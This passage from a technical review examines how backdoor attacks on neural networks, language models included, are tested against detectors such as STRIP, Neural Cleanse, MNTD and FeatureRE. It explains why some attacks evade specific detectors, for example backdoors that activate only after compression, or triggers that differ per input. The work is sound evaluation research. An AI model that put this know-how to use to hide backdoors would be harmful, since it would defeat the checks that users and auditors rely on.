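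*k*-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the detection happens in the next step, when the defender judges the clusters. Chen and colleagues propose three rules:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The defender flags any cluster smaller than the largest share that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.
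- **Silhouette score.** For each sample, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so a sample with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2. The silhouette score of the class is the average over its samples. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the clusters count as distinct.
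- **Reclassification.** The defender retrains the model without one cluster and has the new model classify the samples left out. If they are clean, most should get their own label back. If they are poisoned, most should go to the class they came from. The score is the number that get their own label divided by the number that go to the most common other class, and a score below 1 indicates poison.

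Chen and colleagues applied all three to poisoned and clean versions of ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews. Six of the twenty cases show how the rules can disagree:

| Class | Smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Reclassification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1, poisoned | 15% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Digit 1, clean | 42% | 0.11 | 8.92 |
| Digit 2, poisoned | 15% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Digit 4, clean | 30% | 0.09 | 15.47 |
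| Warning signs, poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning signs, clean | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 |

The reclassification rule gets all twenty cases right. With the silhouette threshold at 0.15, the defender catches seven of the ten poisoned classes and flags no clean ones. At 0.10, the defender catches nine but also flags three clean classes. With relative size, a defender who assumes that at most 20% of a class is poisoned misses poisoned classes. A defender who allows for 35% catches all ten but also flags two clean classes.

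For the warning signs, the clustering separated poisoned from clean samples perfectly, but the silhouette score was the same as for the clean version. An attack paper that used only the silhouette score would wrongly report that the attack evades activation clustering. Chen and colleagues conclude that reclassification is the best rule, but it requires retraining, and Xiang and colleagues consider it impractical when there are many classes.

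Thresholds also differ between papers. Salmi and Bogucka apply a threshold of 0.4 to their amplifier attack. At that threshold, Chen and colleagues' method would have missed every attack they demonstrated it on, because none of their poisoned classes scored above 0.33. Salmi and Bogucka's own attack scored low enough to count as a miss under either paper's threshold.

The silhouette score also depends on the number of dimensions. A single round cloud of points split in half scores about 0.3 in two dimensions but below 0.1 in ten, because the extra dimensions add to the distances both within and between the halves. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) calculates silhouette scores after reducing the activations to two dimensions, where a threshold of 0.15 would be useless. The paper instead compares its scores with each other and infers from their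 similarity that the detector fails. This is more sensible than borrowing a threshold, but the poisoned warning signs show that scores can be similar even when the poisoned samples are perfectly separated from the clean ones.

### Poison from several classes

Both methods look for one group that differs from the rest of a class. An attacker who gives the same false label to samples from several source classes may create several groups instead.

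The variance example shows what this could do to spectral signatures. If the total share of poison stays at 10% but comes equally from four source classes, with each class's poison shifted by 10 in a direction at right angles to the others, the largest variance it adds in any direction falls from 9 to 2.5. With a clean variance of 1, the total is 3.5, which is less than the 4 in the unrelated direction. The method therefore misses the same amount of poison that it found easily when the poison was all shifted in one direction.

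Experiments with activation clustering have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues labelled poisoned stop signs and speed limit signs as warning signs, and the clustering still separated poisoned from clean samples with 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 99.9% on digits when poison from three classes was placed in a class that combined three digits.

Activation clustering did much worse against the single-pixel trigger of Xiang and colleagues. They labelled 1,000 poisoned images each of aeroplanes, cars and horses as birds, and helped the method by telling it which class to inspect and which of the two clusters to remove. Across six trigger strengths, it found between 57% and 87% of the poisoned images. At one strength it found 67%, with a false-positive rate of 10%. That rate is a share of all 50,000 clean images, but the method inspected only the 5,000 clean birds, so it removed practically all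 of them. Retraining disabled the backdoor, but accuracy on clean images fell by almost ten percentage points, about what one would expect from losing one class in ten.

The clusters may have formed around source classes, since the third of the poison that remained is about the size of one source class. This explanation is uncertain, because a backdoor for that source should then have survived the retraining. Having several sources can't fully explain the result anyway, because the results with a single source class were only somewhat better, at 62% to 85%. The faint trigger probably matters more. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise names a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case in which poisoned and clean representations do not separate well.

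Xiang and colleagues' own detector, however, found at least 96% of the poison in every one of these tests, at a false-positive rate of 0.5% or less. It allows any number of clusters per class and checks whether blurring the images changes the model's predictions. They chose its threshold after looking at results for one of the attacks, and *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* warns that the number of clusters the detector selects is very sensitive to the dimension of the activations. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that spectral signatures and activation clustering missed a trace that another method could find.

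### STRIP and its two error rates

STRIP needs no training data, so it suits a user who receives only the model. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, make copies of each incoming image, 100 in most of their experiments, and blend each copy with a different clean image. The model then gives every blend a probability for each class. From these probabilities *y*ᵢ STRIP calculates the entropy

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

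and averages it over the copies. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one class and 1 when it hesitates equally between two. Since a trigger tends to survive the blending, triggered images have lower entropy than clean ones, and STRIP flags any input whose average falls below a boundary.

STRIP's entropy formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the predicted class varies. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. Peng and colleagues expected their under-confident backdoors to defeat STRIP. Suppose a model with such a backdoor gives the target class a probability of 0.55 and another class 0.45 on each of 100 copies. The entropy is 0.99, well above the boundaries of 0.20 to 0.46 that Gao and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so the input passes. Yet the model has predicted the target class for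 all 100 copies, which a defender who counted predictions would notice.

STRIP's false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and its false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. A defender has no triggered inputs to set the boundary with, so Gao and colleagues use clean inputs alone. They fit a normal distribution to the clean inputs' entropies, choose an acceptable false rejection rate, say 1%, and put the boundary at the value below which 1% of that distribution lies. They can then measure the false acceptance rate.

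Their results for a small square trigger on handwritten digits show why the order matters:

| False rejection rate, set in advance | Entropy boundary | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.058 | 0.75% |
| 2% | 0.046 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.026 | 1.85% |

All three rows describe the same attack on the same model. If one paper reported a false acceptance rate of 0.75% and another reported 1.85%, and neither gave the false rejection rate, a reader would conclude that the second attack was more than twice as good at evading STRIP. An author can obtain any false acceptance rate from 0% to 100% by moving the boundary far enough, so two attacks are comparable only at the same false rejection rate.

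The false acceptance rate cannot be worked out from average entropies, because it depends on how many triggered signals fall below the cutoff for roughly the lowest 1% of clean ones. Salmi and Bogucka report nearly equal means for clean and triggered signals, which suggests a large overlap but is not enough to calculate the rate.

STRIP can detect some attacks that Neural Cleanse struggles with. Gao and colleagues overlaid a semi-transparent cartoon figure on the whole image, a trigger far larger than Neural Cleanse can usually handle, and both of STRIP's error rates were 0%. They also put ten triggers into one CIFAR-10 model, each with its own target class. Neural Cleanse's index cannot work when every class is a target, but STRIP missed at most 0.1% of triggered inputs at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. An attack that evades one of these detectors may therefore be easy for the other to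 detect.

Source-specific backdoors, which respond to the trigger only on inputs from certain classes, are harder for STRIP to detect. Gao and colleagues trained a model to classify inputs from seven of its ten classes as "horse" when the trigger was present. The trigger worked on 98.2% of inputs from those seven classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a triggered input with a ship or truck may therefore stop the backdoor from firing, which would raise the entropy. Clean and triggered inputs still had visibly different entropy distributions, and Gao and colleagues think a defender with some triggered samples could tell them apart. They accept that STRIP appears to be ineffective without such samples.

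### When the training set holds no poison

When an attacker changes a model's weights directly, there are no poisoned samples for spectral signatures or activation clustering to find. The share of poisoned samples these methods detect is zero out of zero, which is undefined. Reporting this as a miss credits the attack with evading a test that could not have caught it.

Some papers run the test anyway, on other data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies triggers that work on models nobody has poisoned. It applies activation clustering to validation images, comparing sets of clean images with sets that also contain triggered ones. The silhouette scores overlap, and many of the clean sets score higher than the mixed ones. Because the comparison includes a clean baseline, it is decent evidence that the silhouette score can't pick out triggered inputs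 in these models. It doesn't show how well activation clustering finds poisoned training samples, since there were none.

When the attacker poisons the training data, as Salmi and Bogucka did, a detector can be tested on the poisoned training samples themselves. Testing it on triggered inputs instead answers a different question. The model has learned the poisoned samples with their false labels, but it has never seen the triggered test inputs, and some of those will fail to activate the backdoor. The proportions also differ, because the attacker chooses how much of a class to poison and the experimenter chooses how many test inputs carry the trigger. With equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, the shift of 10 in the earlier example would add a variance of 25, compared with 0.99 at a 1% share. A detector could therefore succeed in such a test and fail on the real training set, or the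 reverse.

### Plots in place of detection rates

Many papers support their claims about detection with a plot. They reduce the representations to two dimensions and colour the poisoned samples differently from the clean ones, so the reader can see whether the two groups mix. Some use principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Others use t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours together but does not preserve longer distances.

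*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) uses t-SNE plots to show that several attacks on CIFAR-10 produce two separate clusters in the target class. It calls the expectation that this will always happen the latent separability assumption, and describes it as the basis of a family of detectors. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) use similar plots to argue that poisoned samples are easy to detect when attackers choose them at random. These samples mostly form their own cluster, which He and colleagues say spectral signatures and successors such as SPECTRE could easily find. They also measure distances in the full representation, which are stronger evidence than the plots because they do not depend on reducing the representation to two dimensions.

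A visible gap shows that the two groups differ, but not that a detector will find the difference, because the defender sees the same plot without the colours that mark the groups and has to choose a threshold.

A plot in which the colours mix is even weaker evidence, because the separation may lie in a direction the plot leaves out. In the variance example at a 1% share, the shifted direction had a variance of 1.99. If clean samples had variances of 4 and 3 in two other directions, a plot of the top two principal components would show those two directions and omit the shifted one. Poisoned and clean samples would look mixed, even though they lie ten standard deviations apart in the shifted direction.

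*Check Your Other Door!* relies on figures in this way for spectral signatures, reporting that the method "fails to find two separate clusters" when 0.4% of the training data is poisoned. But spectral signatures ranks samples by score and removes the highest, without looking for clusters, so it can remove most of the poison even where the scores of clean and poisoned samples overlap. The number of poisoned samples among those removed, at a stated removal rate, would show whether the method missed the attack.

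## What counts as evading a detector

An attack evades a detector if the detector fails to flag it at a stated threshold and false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models, samples or inputs that the detector flags at that threshold. Both are needed because any detector misses every attack if its threshold is high enough, and the same threshold can give very different false-positive rates on different networks and datasets.

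A single backdoored model either evades a detector or does not. But an attack can produce many models, so it has a detection rate, which is the fraction of those models that the detector flags. An attack can evade a detector completely even if this rate is above zero. For example, if the detector flags 10% of clean models and 10% of the attack's models, it does no better than picking models at random.

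### Four ways to report one result

Suppose a detector gives ten clean models scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9. It gives five backdoored models scores of 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.95. An attack paper could report these results in any of four ways:

| What the paper reports | Result | How it reads |
|---|---|---|
| A raw score | The median backdoored model scores 1.7 | Unclear without the clean scores |
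| A verdict at a threshold of 2 | 0 of 5 flagged | The attack evades the detector |
| The detection rate at a 10% false-positive rate | 4 of 5 flagged | The detector catches most of the models |
| The AUC | 0.90 | The detector separates the two groups well |

For the third row, the defender lowers the threshold to 1.5, which produces one false alarm in ten. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here the backdoored model scores higher in 45 of the 50 pairs, so the AUC is 0.90. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

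AUC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but a defender has to choose one, and AUC does not show how well the detector works at the false-positive rates the defender can accept. One detector might catch 80% of backdoored models with no false alarms, then improve slowly as the threshold falls. Another might catch no backdoored models until it flags 10% of clean ones, then catch them all. Both can have an AUC of 0.90, but only the first is useful to a defender who can tolerate few false alarms.

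A threshold can also stop working while the AUC stays high. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for language models whose score, the acceptance rate, is lower when a prompt contains the trigger. Clean prompts averaged about 0.83 on maths problems but 0.68 on summarisation tasks, so a threshold set on the maths problems could flag many harmless summarisation prompts. The AUC on summarisation was still 0.874, so the detector could distinguish clean from triggered prompts with a new threshold.

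AUC therefore favours defenders, because using it means assuming that they can find the right threshold. A low AUC is better evidence for an attacker's claim than a miss at one fixed threshold, since an AUC near 0.5 usually means that no other threshold would have helped much. A high AUC is weaker evidence for a defender's claim than a detection at one fixed threshold, because it doesn't show whether anyone could have chosen the threshold in advance. The organisers of a US government research programme on backdoor detection used AUC alongside cross-entropy, which scores the probabilities a detector assigns. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), they used AUC to avoid penalising detectors for badly calibrated probabilities and to focus on how well they told models apart.

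### Why one study dropped the threshold of 2

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) replaced Neural Cleanse's threshold with AUC because, at a threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of 10 clean models that used MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, on the GTSRB traffic signs. The study also calls the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

One attack hides a backdoor that activates only when a user compresses the model, by pruning connections or storing numbers at lower precision. In one test on traffic signs, the full-size model classified 97.7% of triggered images correctly, about the same as its accuracy on clean images. After pruning, the attack succeeded 96.7% of the time. A model repository that tests only the full-size version would be testing it while the backdoor is inactive.

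The study tested 36 settings, combining two datasets, three networks and six versions of the attack. In each, it compared the highest anomaly index of five backdoored models with that of ten clean ones. Neural Cleanse had AUCs between 0.8 and 1 on ordinary backdoors, but its AUC exceeded 0.8 in only two of the 36 settings with the new attack. With a threshold set to flag at most one of the ten clean models, Neural Cleanse caught none of the five backdoored models in nine of the settings.

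The two measures did not always rank the settings in the same order. One setting had an AUC of 0.70 and a detection rate of 20%, while another had an AUC of 0.58 and a detection rate of 60%. The second attack looks stealthier if a paper reports only AUC, but the first does if it reports only detection rates. However, each setting had five backdoored models, so the detection rates differ by only two models.

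### Right models, wrong reason

The study then checked whether Neural Cleanse had found the backdoor's actual target class. It nearly always had for ordinary backdoors, but usually had not for the new attack. In one setting, every backdoored model had a higher maximum index than every clean model, giving an AUC of 1. When the study replaced each backdoored model's maximum with the index of its target class, the AUC fell to 0.2. This second AUC did not exceed 0.4 in any of the 36 settings.

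Chance in this comparison is an AUC well below 0.5, because it compares a single class with the highest-scoring class in a clean model. If the target were an ordinary class, it would score higher in about one comparison in 11 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and one in 44 on GTSRB, which has 43, giving AUCs of about 0.09 and 0.02. The study's lower figures average 0.17 and 0.09, so the target classes stood out slightly more than ordinary classes would, but far too little for a defender to identify them.

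Identifying the wrong target matters more for removing a backdoor than for detecting it, as with Xue and colleagues' three-trigger attack. In the setting with an AUC of 1, a user who rejected every flagged model would still be safe.

The backdoor was inactive in all these models, so Neural Cleanse may have reached a perfect AUC by detecting the effects of training a model for compression. The study tested this possibility with a second detector, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which uses thousands of example models to train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. On GTSRB, MNTD's AUCs for the standard version of the attack were between 0.01 and 0.36, which means that it usually rated backdoored models as cleaner than clean ones. Its AUCs were just as low, between 0.00 and 0.34, for models trained for compression without any backdoor, so MNTD was responding to the training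 method.

A detector with an AUC of 0.01 separates backdoored models from clean ones as well as a detector with an AUC of 0.99, so the low score isn't evidence of exceptional stealth. The study points out that a defender could reverse the detector's output to make it nearly perfect. That would work only if all the clean models had ordinary training, because the reversed scores would also flag clean models trained for compression.

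Both detectors worked much better on the compressed models. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of at least 0.78 in five of six settings, and MNTD had at least 0.89 in eight of nine. The attack therefore evades detectors when they are run on the uncompressed model, and the study recommends testing models in the form people will use.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation* (2022) found that MNTD was sensitive to more ordinary differences in training. On CIFAR-10, its AUC fell from 96% to 50% when the clean test models were trained for eight epochs instead of four. The detector seemed to give higher scores to better-trained models, whether or not they had a backdoor. In a test with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, all fully trained, the AUC was 43%, and it dropped to 13% when the clean models were trained for even longer.

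Even where MNTD's AUC was good, the evaluation could not reliably classify models as clean or backdoored. MNTD's published code set its threshold using the test models' scores, which a defender would not have. When *Towards A Critical Evaluation* set the threshold using the training models instead, accuracy fell to about 50% on 512 test models, half of them backdoored. In one case, the threshold from the training models was −4.7, but the right threshold for the test models was about 16.

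### Controls

A positive control checks whether the detector, set up as in the main test, catches an attack it is known to catch. The ordinary backdoors in the compression study were positive controls. MNTD reached an AUC of only 0.60 on them in one type of network on CIFAR-10, apparently because its classifier had not trained properly, so a miss by MNTD in that setup would not be evidence of stealth.

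*Towards A Critical Evaluation* shows how easily a missing positive control could mislead an author. It tested ABS, a 2019 detector that looks for individual neurons able to push the model into one class. ABS could detect a backdoor triggered by a simple white patch when half the training data were poisoned. It missed the same kind of backdoor when 11% were poisoned, although the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. If an attack paper poisoned 5% of the data and reported that ABS missed its sophisticated new trigger, readers could not know without a positive control that ABS would probably have missed a white patch too.

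A negative control runs the detector on clean models or data to measure false alarms. The clean models need to resemble the attacked ones in everything except the backdoor, including how they were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which detects backdoors in language models from changes to their weights, measured its false-positive rate on clean models that had all been trained the same way. In a later test, its detector flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) a quarter of the usual one, and both scored about 5% above the threshold. Rescaling the scores removed both false alarms without losing any detections of backdoored models in that test.

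New attacks often use a new training method. If an attack paper compares its backdoored models with clean ones trained in the usual way, the training method may create or hide a difference in detector scores. The compression study avoided this problem by training clean models with its own method but without the trigger.

Clean models can also trigger false alarms without any change in training method. The TrojAI report found that some had a "natural vulnerability", or had learned accidental patterns that detectors flagged as backdoors. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging these models would also let more backdoored ones pass. If an attack paper tests only a few clean models, it may include none of this kind, and its results would then be a poor guide to where a defender would set the threshold.

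The backdoor also has to work in the models under test. Abad and colleagues ran three detectors against five attacks and found low detection rates for two of the attacks on MNIST. They note that these two attacks hardly worked there, so the detectors had little to find. A paper should therefore report the attack success rate for the same models used to test the detector.

### Detectors outside their scope

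Some detectors miss a backdoor because they were built for a different kind of model. BadEncoder attacks image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. When other people build classifiers on a backdoored encoder, those classifiers inherit the backdoor. Neural Cleanse works by comparing a classifier's classes, so it cannot run on an encoder, which has no classes.

BadEncoder tested Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on a backdoored encoder, one for each of three datasets. The anomaly indices were 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25, and the paper concluded that Neural Cleanse could not detect the attack. This is a fair test for someone who receives only the classifier, but it does not show whether someone who has the encoder could find the backdoor there. The test also used only one classifier per dataset and no clean classifiers for comparison, which matters most for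 the 1.94 because it is just below Neural Cleanse's detection threshold of 2.

The designers also tested MNTD on ten clean and ten backdoored classifiers. Its average accuracy over 50 training runs was 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.00. MNTD probably classified all 20 the same way, since it got exactly half of them right every time. The classifiers may have looked alike, or the threshold may have been wrong, as in the 2022 evaluation. An AUC would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The designers then adapted MNTD to encoders and got an accuracy of 0.52, but they used only three clean and three backdoored encoders.

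Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, present an attack that lets the attacker choose any class as the target each time. They tested it against Neural Cleanse, STRIP and spectral signatures, which they acknowledge were all designed for weaker attacks with one target class. Neural Cleanse predictably missed it, because its anomaly index cannot work when every class is a target.

Doan and colleagues' use of spectral signatures raises more doubts. The method inspects the poisoned training data, which the user would not normally have because the attacker in their scenario delivers a finished model. They also describe calculating the top direction from clean samples alone, whereas the original method includes the suspect ones. That direction shows only how clean images differ from one another, and poisoned samples need not stand out along it. The scores of clean and poisoned samples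 overlap in their plots, but the original method might have found a gap.

Testing an attack against a detector that was not designed to catch it still has some use, because users who rely on Neural Cleanse learn that it offers no protection against this attack. But the result is much weaker evidence that the attack is hard to detect, since a detector designed for many target classes might find it easily.

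### How many models a claim needs

Suppose an author trains five backdoored models and the detector flags none of them. The detection rate in the sample is zero, but the true rate could be much higher. A detector that catches 45% of such models would miss all five about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the detection rate is therefore about 45%.

In general, the upper bound after *n* models without a detection is

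1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends it for early trials, partly because it also works for confidence levels other than 95%.

| Backdoored models tested, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
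| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Many attack papers give one Neural Cleanse score per dataset, which puts them in the first row. The models have to come from separate training runs. Sending 10,000 triggered images to one model gives a precise figure for that model only. For STRIP, which checks inputs, that figure may be what a user of the model wants to know, but it does not show how STRIP would perform if the attacker trained the model again.

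Small samples also make comparisons between attacks unreliable. The compression study tested a version of its attack that was meant to be stealthier. Across the pruning settings, Neural Cleanse caught 17 of 60 models with this version (28%) and 21 of 60 with the standard one (35%), at a threshold that flagged at most one clean model in ten. The difference of four models could easily be due to chance.

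False-positive rates have the same problem. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested detectors on 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters, which are small add-ons that change a language model's behaviour. It set each threshold just high enough to flag none of the clean adapters. By the formula above, a detector that flags none of four clean adapters could still have a false-positive rate of up to 53%. The true rate may be even less certain because the same four adapters determined the threshold. According to the paper, testing more clean adapters could raise the thresholds and lower the detection rates.

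*IDEA* (2026), which detects backdoors in AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface, handles this better. It sets its threshold on one group of clean steps, measures false positives on another, and gives a 95% interval for each rate. No application appears in both groups, so the detector cannot benefit from having seen the same software before.

### How much the set-up changes results

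In the largest review of testing practice, Abad and colleagues recorded how 183 papers tested their defences. The papers appeared between 2018 and 2025, almost all at nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, which both contain tiny images, and only about 20% used ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most did not discuss what their defence does to a clean model, and only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

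The papers did not all report the same basic measures. Between 65% and 80% gave the attack success rate, depending on the type of conference, and fewer than half gave clean accuracy. A defence can lower the attack success rate by ruining the model, so neither figure means much without the other.

The review then ran more than 3,000 experiments of its own, covering three datasets, four networks, five attacks and four poisoning rates, as well as cases without poison. It tested 16 defences according to the abstract and 15 according to the text, all with the default settings in their published code. Most of the results concern removal, since they give the attack success rate after the defence is applied, but they show how much a verdict can depend on the set-up.

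MetaSift, which tries to pick out clean training data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet. It reduced attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between about 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it left the models with an average accuracy of about 12%. Whether MetaSift looks useless or like the best defence available therefore depends on which of the two datasets is used to test it.

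The type of network also mattered. On CIFAR-100, the Trap and Replace defence left the attack with a success rate of about 7% on one network and 51% on another. Results varied between training runs too. When the same BadNets attack was repeated ten times on the same network, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them.

Abad and colleagues trained ten backdoored models in each set-up and tested them with Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN. Where the attacks worked, the detectors caught BadNets and AdvDoor across different networks but missed the clean-label attack Narcissus. Missing Narcissus is better evidence of evasion than a single score, because the same detectors caught other attacks in the same experiment. The results also varied with the set-up, so testing a single network and dataset would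 not have been enough to establish evasion.

### The cost of doing it properly

Full controls require a lot of computation. Abad and colleagues completed 2,798 experiments, which took more than 170 days of computing time, and some runs on ImageNet failed because they took too long or needed too much memory. Researchers who propose an attack might reasonably object that they can't repeat such an effort for every detector.

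But most attack papers use small images, where a basic set of controls is practical. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation*, fully training a medium-sized network took about an hour on one ordinary graphics card. At that rate, training 20 clean models and 20 backdoored ones would take less than two days. Running Neural Cleanse would add a few minutes per model on a ten-class dataset. The objection is much stronger for ImageNet and for large language models, where even five training runs may take too much compute. Researchers can then still report results for the few models they have and limit the claim to those models.

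A better argument for using a detector's default settings is that researchers who propose an attack want the detector to fail, and if they could adjust it freely, they might find settings at which it does. Using the published defaults prevents this and makes papers easier to compare. Abad and colleagues call the defaults the only fair and realistic option for their own experiments, although they accept that using them probably made several defences look worse than they are.

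However, the default settings can bias the result. A threshold of 2 flagged more than half of the clean MobileNet models in the compression study, and on other networks it may be too high to catch anything. Authors can correct this by choosing a false-positive rate before the test and using clean models' scores to set the matching threshold. Leaving the detector's other settings at their defaults keeps them from tuning it to miss their attack. A positive control then shows whether those defaults work on that network and dataset. If the detector misses an ordinary patch backdoor under the same conditions, its failure to flag the new attack is not evidence of stealth.

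## Overfitting to known detectors

The third premise is that a miss carries over to detectors that played no part in designing the attack. An attack can overfit to detectors much as a classifier overfits to its training examples. An overfitted attack evades the detectors used in its design better than simpler attacks do, but loses that advantage on held-out detectors. This can happen even if nobody tunes the attack against a detector's score. A designer who knows that Neural Cleanse looks for small, fixed patterns may choose a trigger that is neither small nor fixed.

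### Comparing a new attack with a simple one

When a later detector catches an attack that evaded earlier ones, the attack may be overfitted to the earlier detectors, or the later detector may be better against every attack. An attack can also evade the earlier detectors because it is harder to detect in general, in which case it should do well against later ones too. Running the same detectors on a simple baseline, such as an ordinary patch backdoor, helps distinguish these explanations.

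The figures in this table are invented detection rates at a false-positive rate of 5%. The new attack's advantage is the patch's detection rate minus its own.

| Explanation | Design-time detector: patch | Design-time detector: new attack | Held-out detector: patch | Held-out detector: new attack | Advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 80% | 10% | 72% | 70% | 70, then 2 |
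| Better detector | 15% | 10% | 75% | 70% | 5, then 5 |
| Harder to find in general | 80% | 10% | 78% | 14% | 70, then 64 |

The new attack has the same two detection rates in the first two rows, so readers of a paper that reported only those rates could not tell whether the attack overfit to the design-time detector or the held-out detector was simply better. In the first row, the design-time detector caught the patch easily, which gave the new attack a large lead that disappeared on the held-out detector. In the second, the design-time detector also missed the patch, so the new attack's lead was small from the start.

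If the held-out detector flags 100% of both attacks, the new attack's advantage is zero, but the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Lowering the false-positive rate until the detector sometimes misses the patch would show whether the new attack is harder to find. A detector that catches nothing also gives an advantage of zero, so the baseline has to serve as a positive control.

Small samples also make the advantage hard to estimate precisely. With 20 models per attack and detection rates near 75%, its margin of error is about ±27 percentage points.

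### Attacks that passed Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse represents a trigger as a mask and a pattern, which poorly describe the triggers used by three well-known attacks on image classifiers. The input-aware attack (2020) gives each image a different trigger, WaNet (2021) warps the image slightly, and Bpp (2022) coarsens its colours. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) describes WaNet and Bpp as attempts to bypass defences that examine the input, such as Neural Cleanse. Later detectors look for the trigger's effect on the model's representations instead.

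One of these is FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei et al. (2022) introduced in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They noticed that triggered inputs produce nearly the same values in certain activations, whatever else is in the image. For each class, FeatureRE trains a network to alter clean images and looks for a small set of activations on which the altered images agree. It then copies those values into the representations of clean images. If the model assigns more than 80% of these images to the class, FeatureRE flags the model.

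BTI-DBF, from 2024, looks for a backdoor without searching each class separately. It divides the representation into features that support the correct prediction and features that lead to a wrong one. It then trains a generator to alter images so that only the second group changes. If the model has a backdoor, it should classify the altered images as the backdoor's target class.

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran all three detectors on CIFAR-10 models, with BadNets and Blend as simpler attacks. Blend, from 2017, overlays a faint picture on the whole image. They trained 20 models per attack and 20 clean models on each of three networks. They also fixed a flaw in BTI-DBF that could put almost every feature in the first group, leaving hardly any in which to find a backdoor. The table pools results from the three networks and uses the repaired BTI-DBF.

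| Models (60 of each) | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| BadNets | 56 | 46 | 53 |
| Blend | 59 | 48 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 48 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| Bpp | 9 | 33 | 50 |

The input-aware attack has a 93-point advantage over BadNets under Neural Cleanse, but this falls to 15 points under FeatureRE and −2 under BTI-DBF. Bpp's advantage over BadNets is 78 points under Neural Cleanse, 22 under FeatureRE and 5 under BTI-DBF. WaNet's is 37, −2 and 8 points, respectively.

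Both newer detectors catch slightly fewer BadNets and Blend models than Neural Cleanse does, and they raise more false alarms. The pattern is therefore much closer to overfitting than to a general improvement in detectors. With 60 models per attack, the margin of error is about 16 points, and the only remaining advantage that clearly exceeds it is Bpp's 22 points under FeatureRE. Bpp may be somewhat harder to detect in general, though by much less than its Neural Cleanse results suggest.

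The original BTI-DBF gives a more extreme result. Xu and colleagues tested it on only one network, where it caught 19 of 20 models backdoored with the newer input-aware attack but only 5 of 20 backdoored with the older BadNets attack.

### Evasion among related detectors

A detector that played no part in an attack's design can still share the weakness that the attack exploits. K-arm appeared in 2021, a year after the input-aware attack, so it cannot have influenced that attack's design. But like Neural Cleanse, it searches for a fixed pattern in the input. In Wang, Mei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, K-arm caught all 20 BadNets models but only 2 of 20 input-aware models.

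FeatureRE caught 19 models in the first of these sets and 20 in the second, and it falsely flagged one of 20 clean models. The input-aware attack's advantage therefore fell from 90 points to 5. An author who had tested only K-arm as a held-out detector would have concluded that the evasion carried over, but it carried over only to a detector that makes the same assumption.

Xu and colleagues' results for Tabor, an extension of Neural Cleanse, fit this explanation. Across the three networks, Tabor and Neural Cleanse each caught 56 of 60 BadNets models and none of the 60 input-aware ones. Testing an attack against both detectors therefore adds little to testing it against one.

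A held-out detector therefore needs to rely on a different assumption from the detectors the attack was built to evade. An older detector can serve if it examines something else. Xu and Koffas similarly say that designers usually build attacks to resist one type of defence. They applied four pruning methods to backdoored models and found that the average success rate of WaNet fell to 2.6%, while that of BadNets fell only to 33.9%. These results concern backdoor removal, not detection, but they show that resistance to defences can be similarly narrow.

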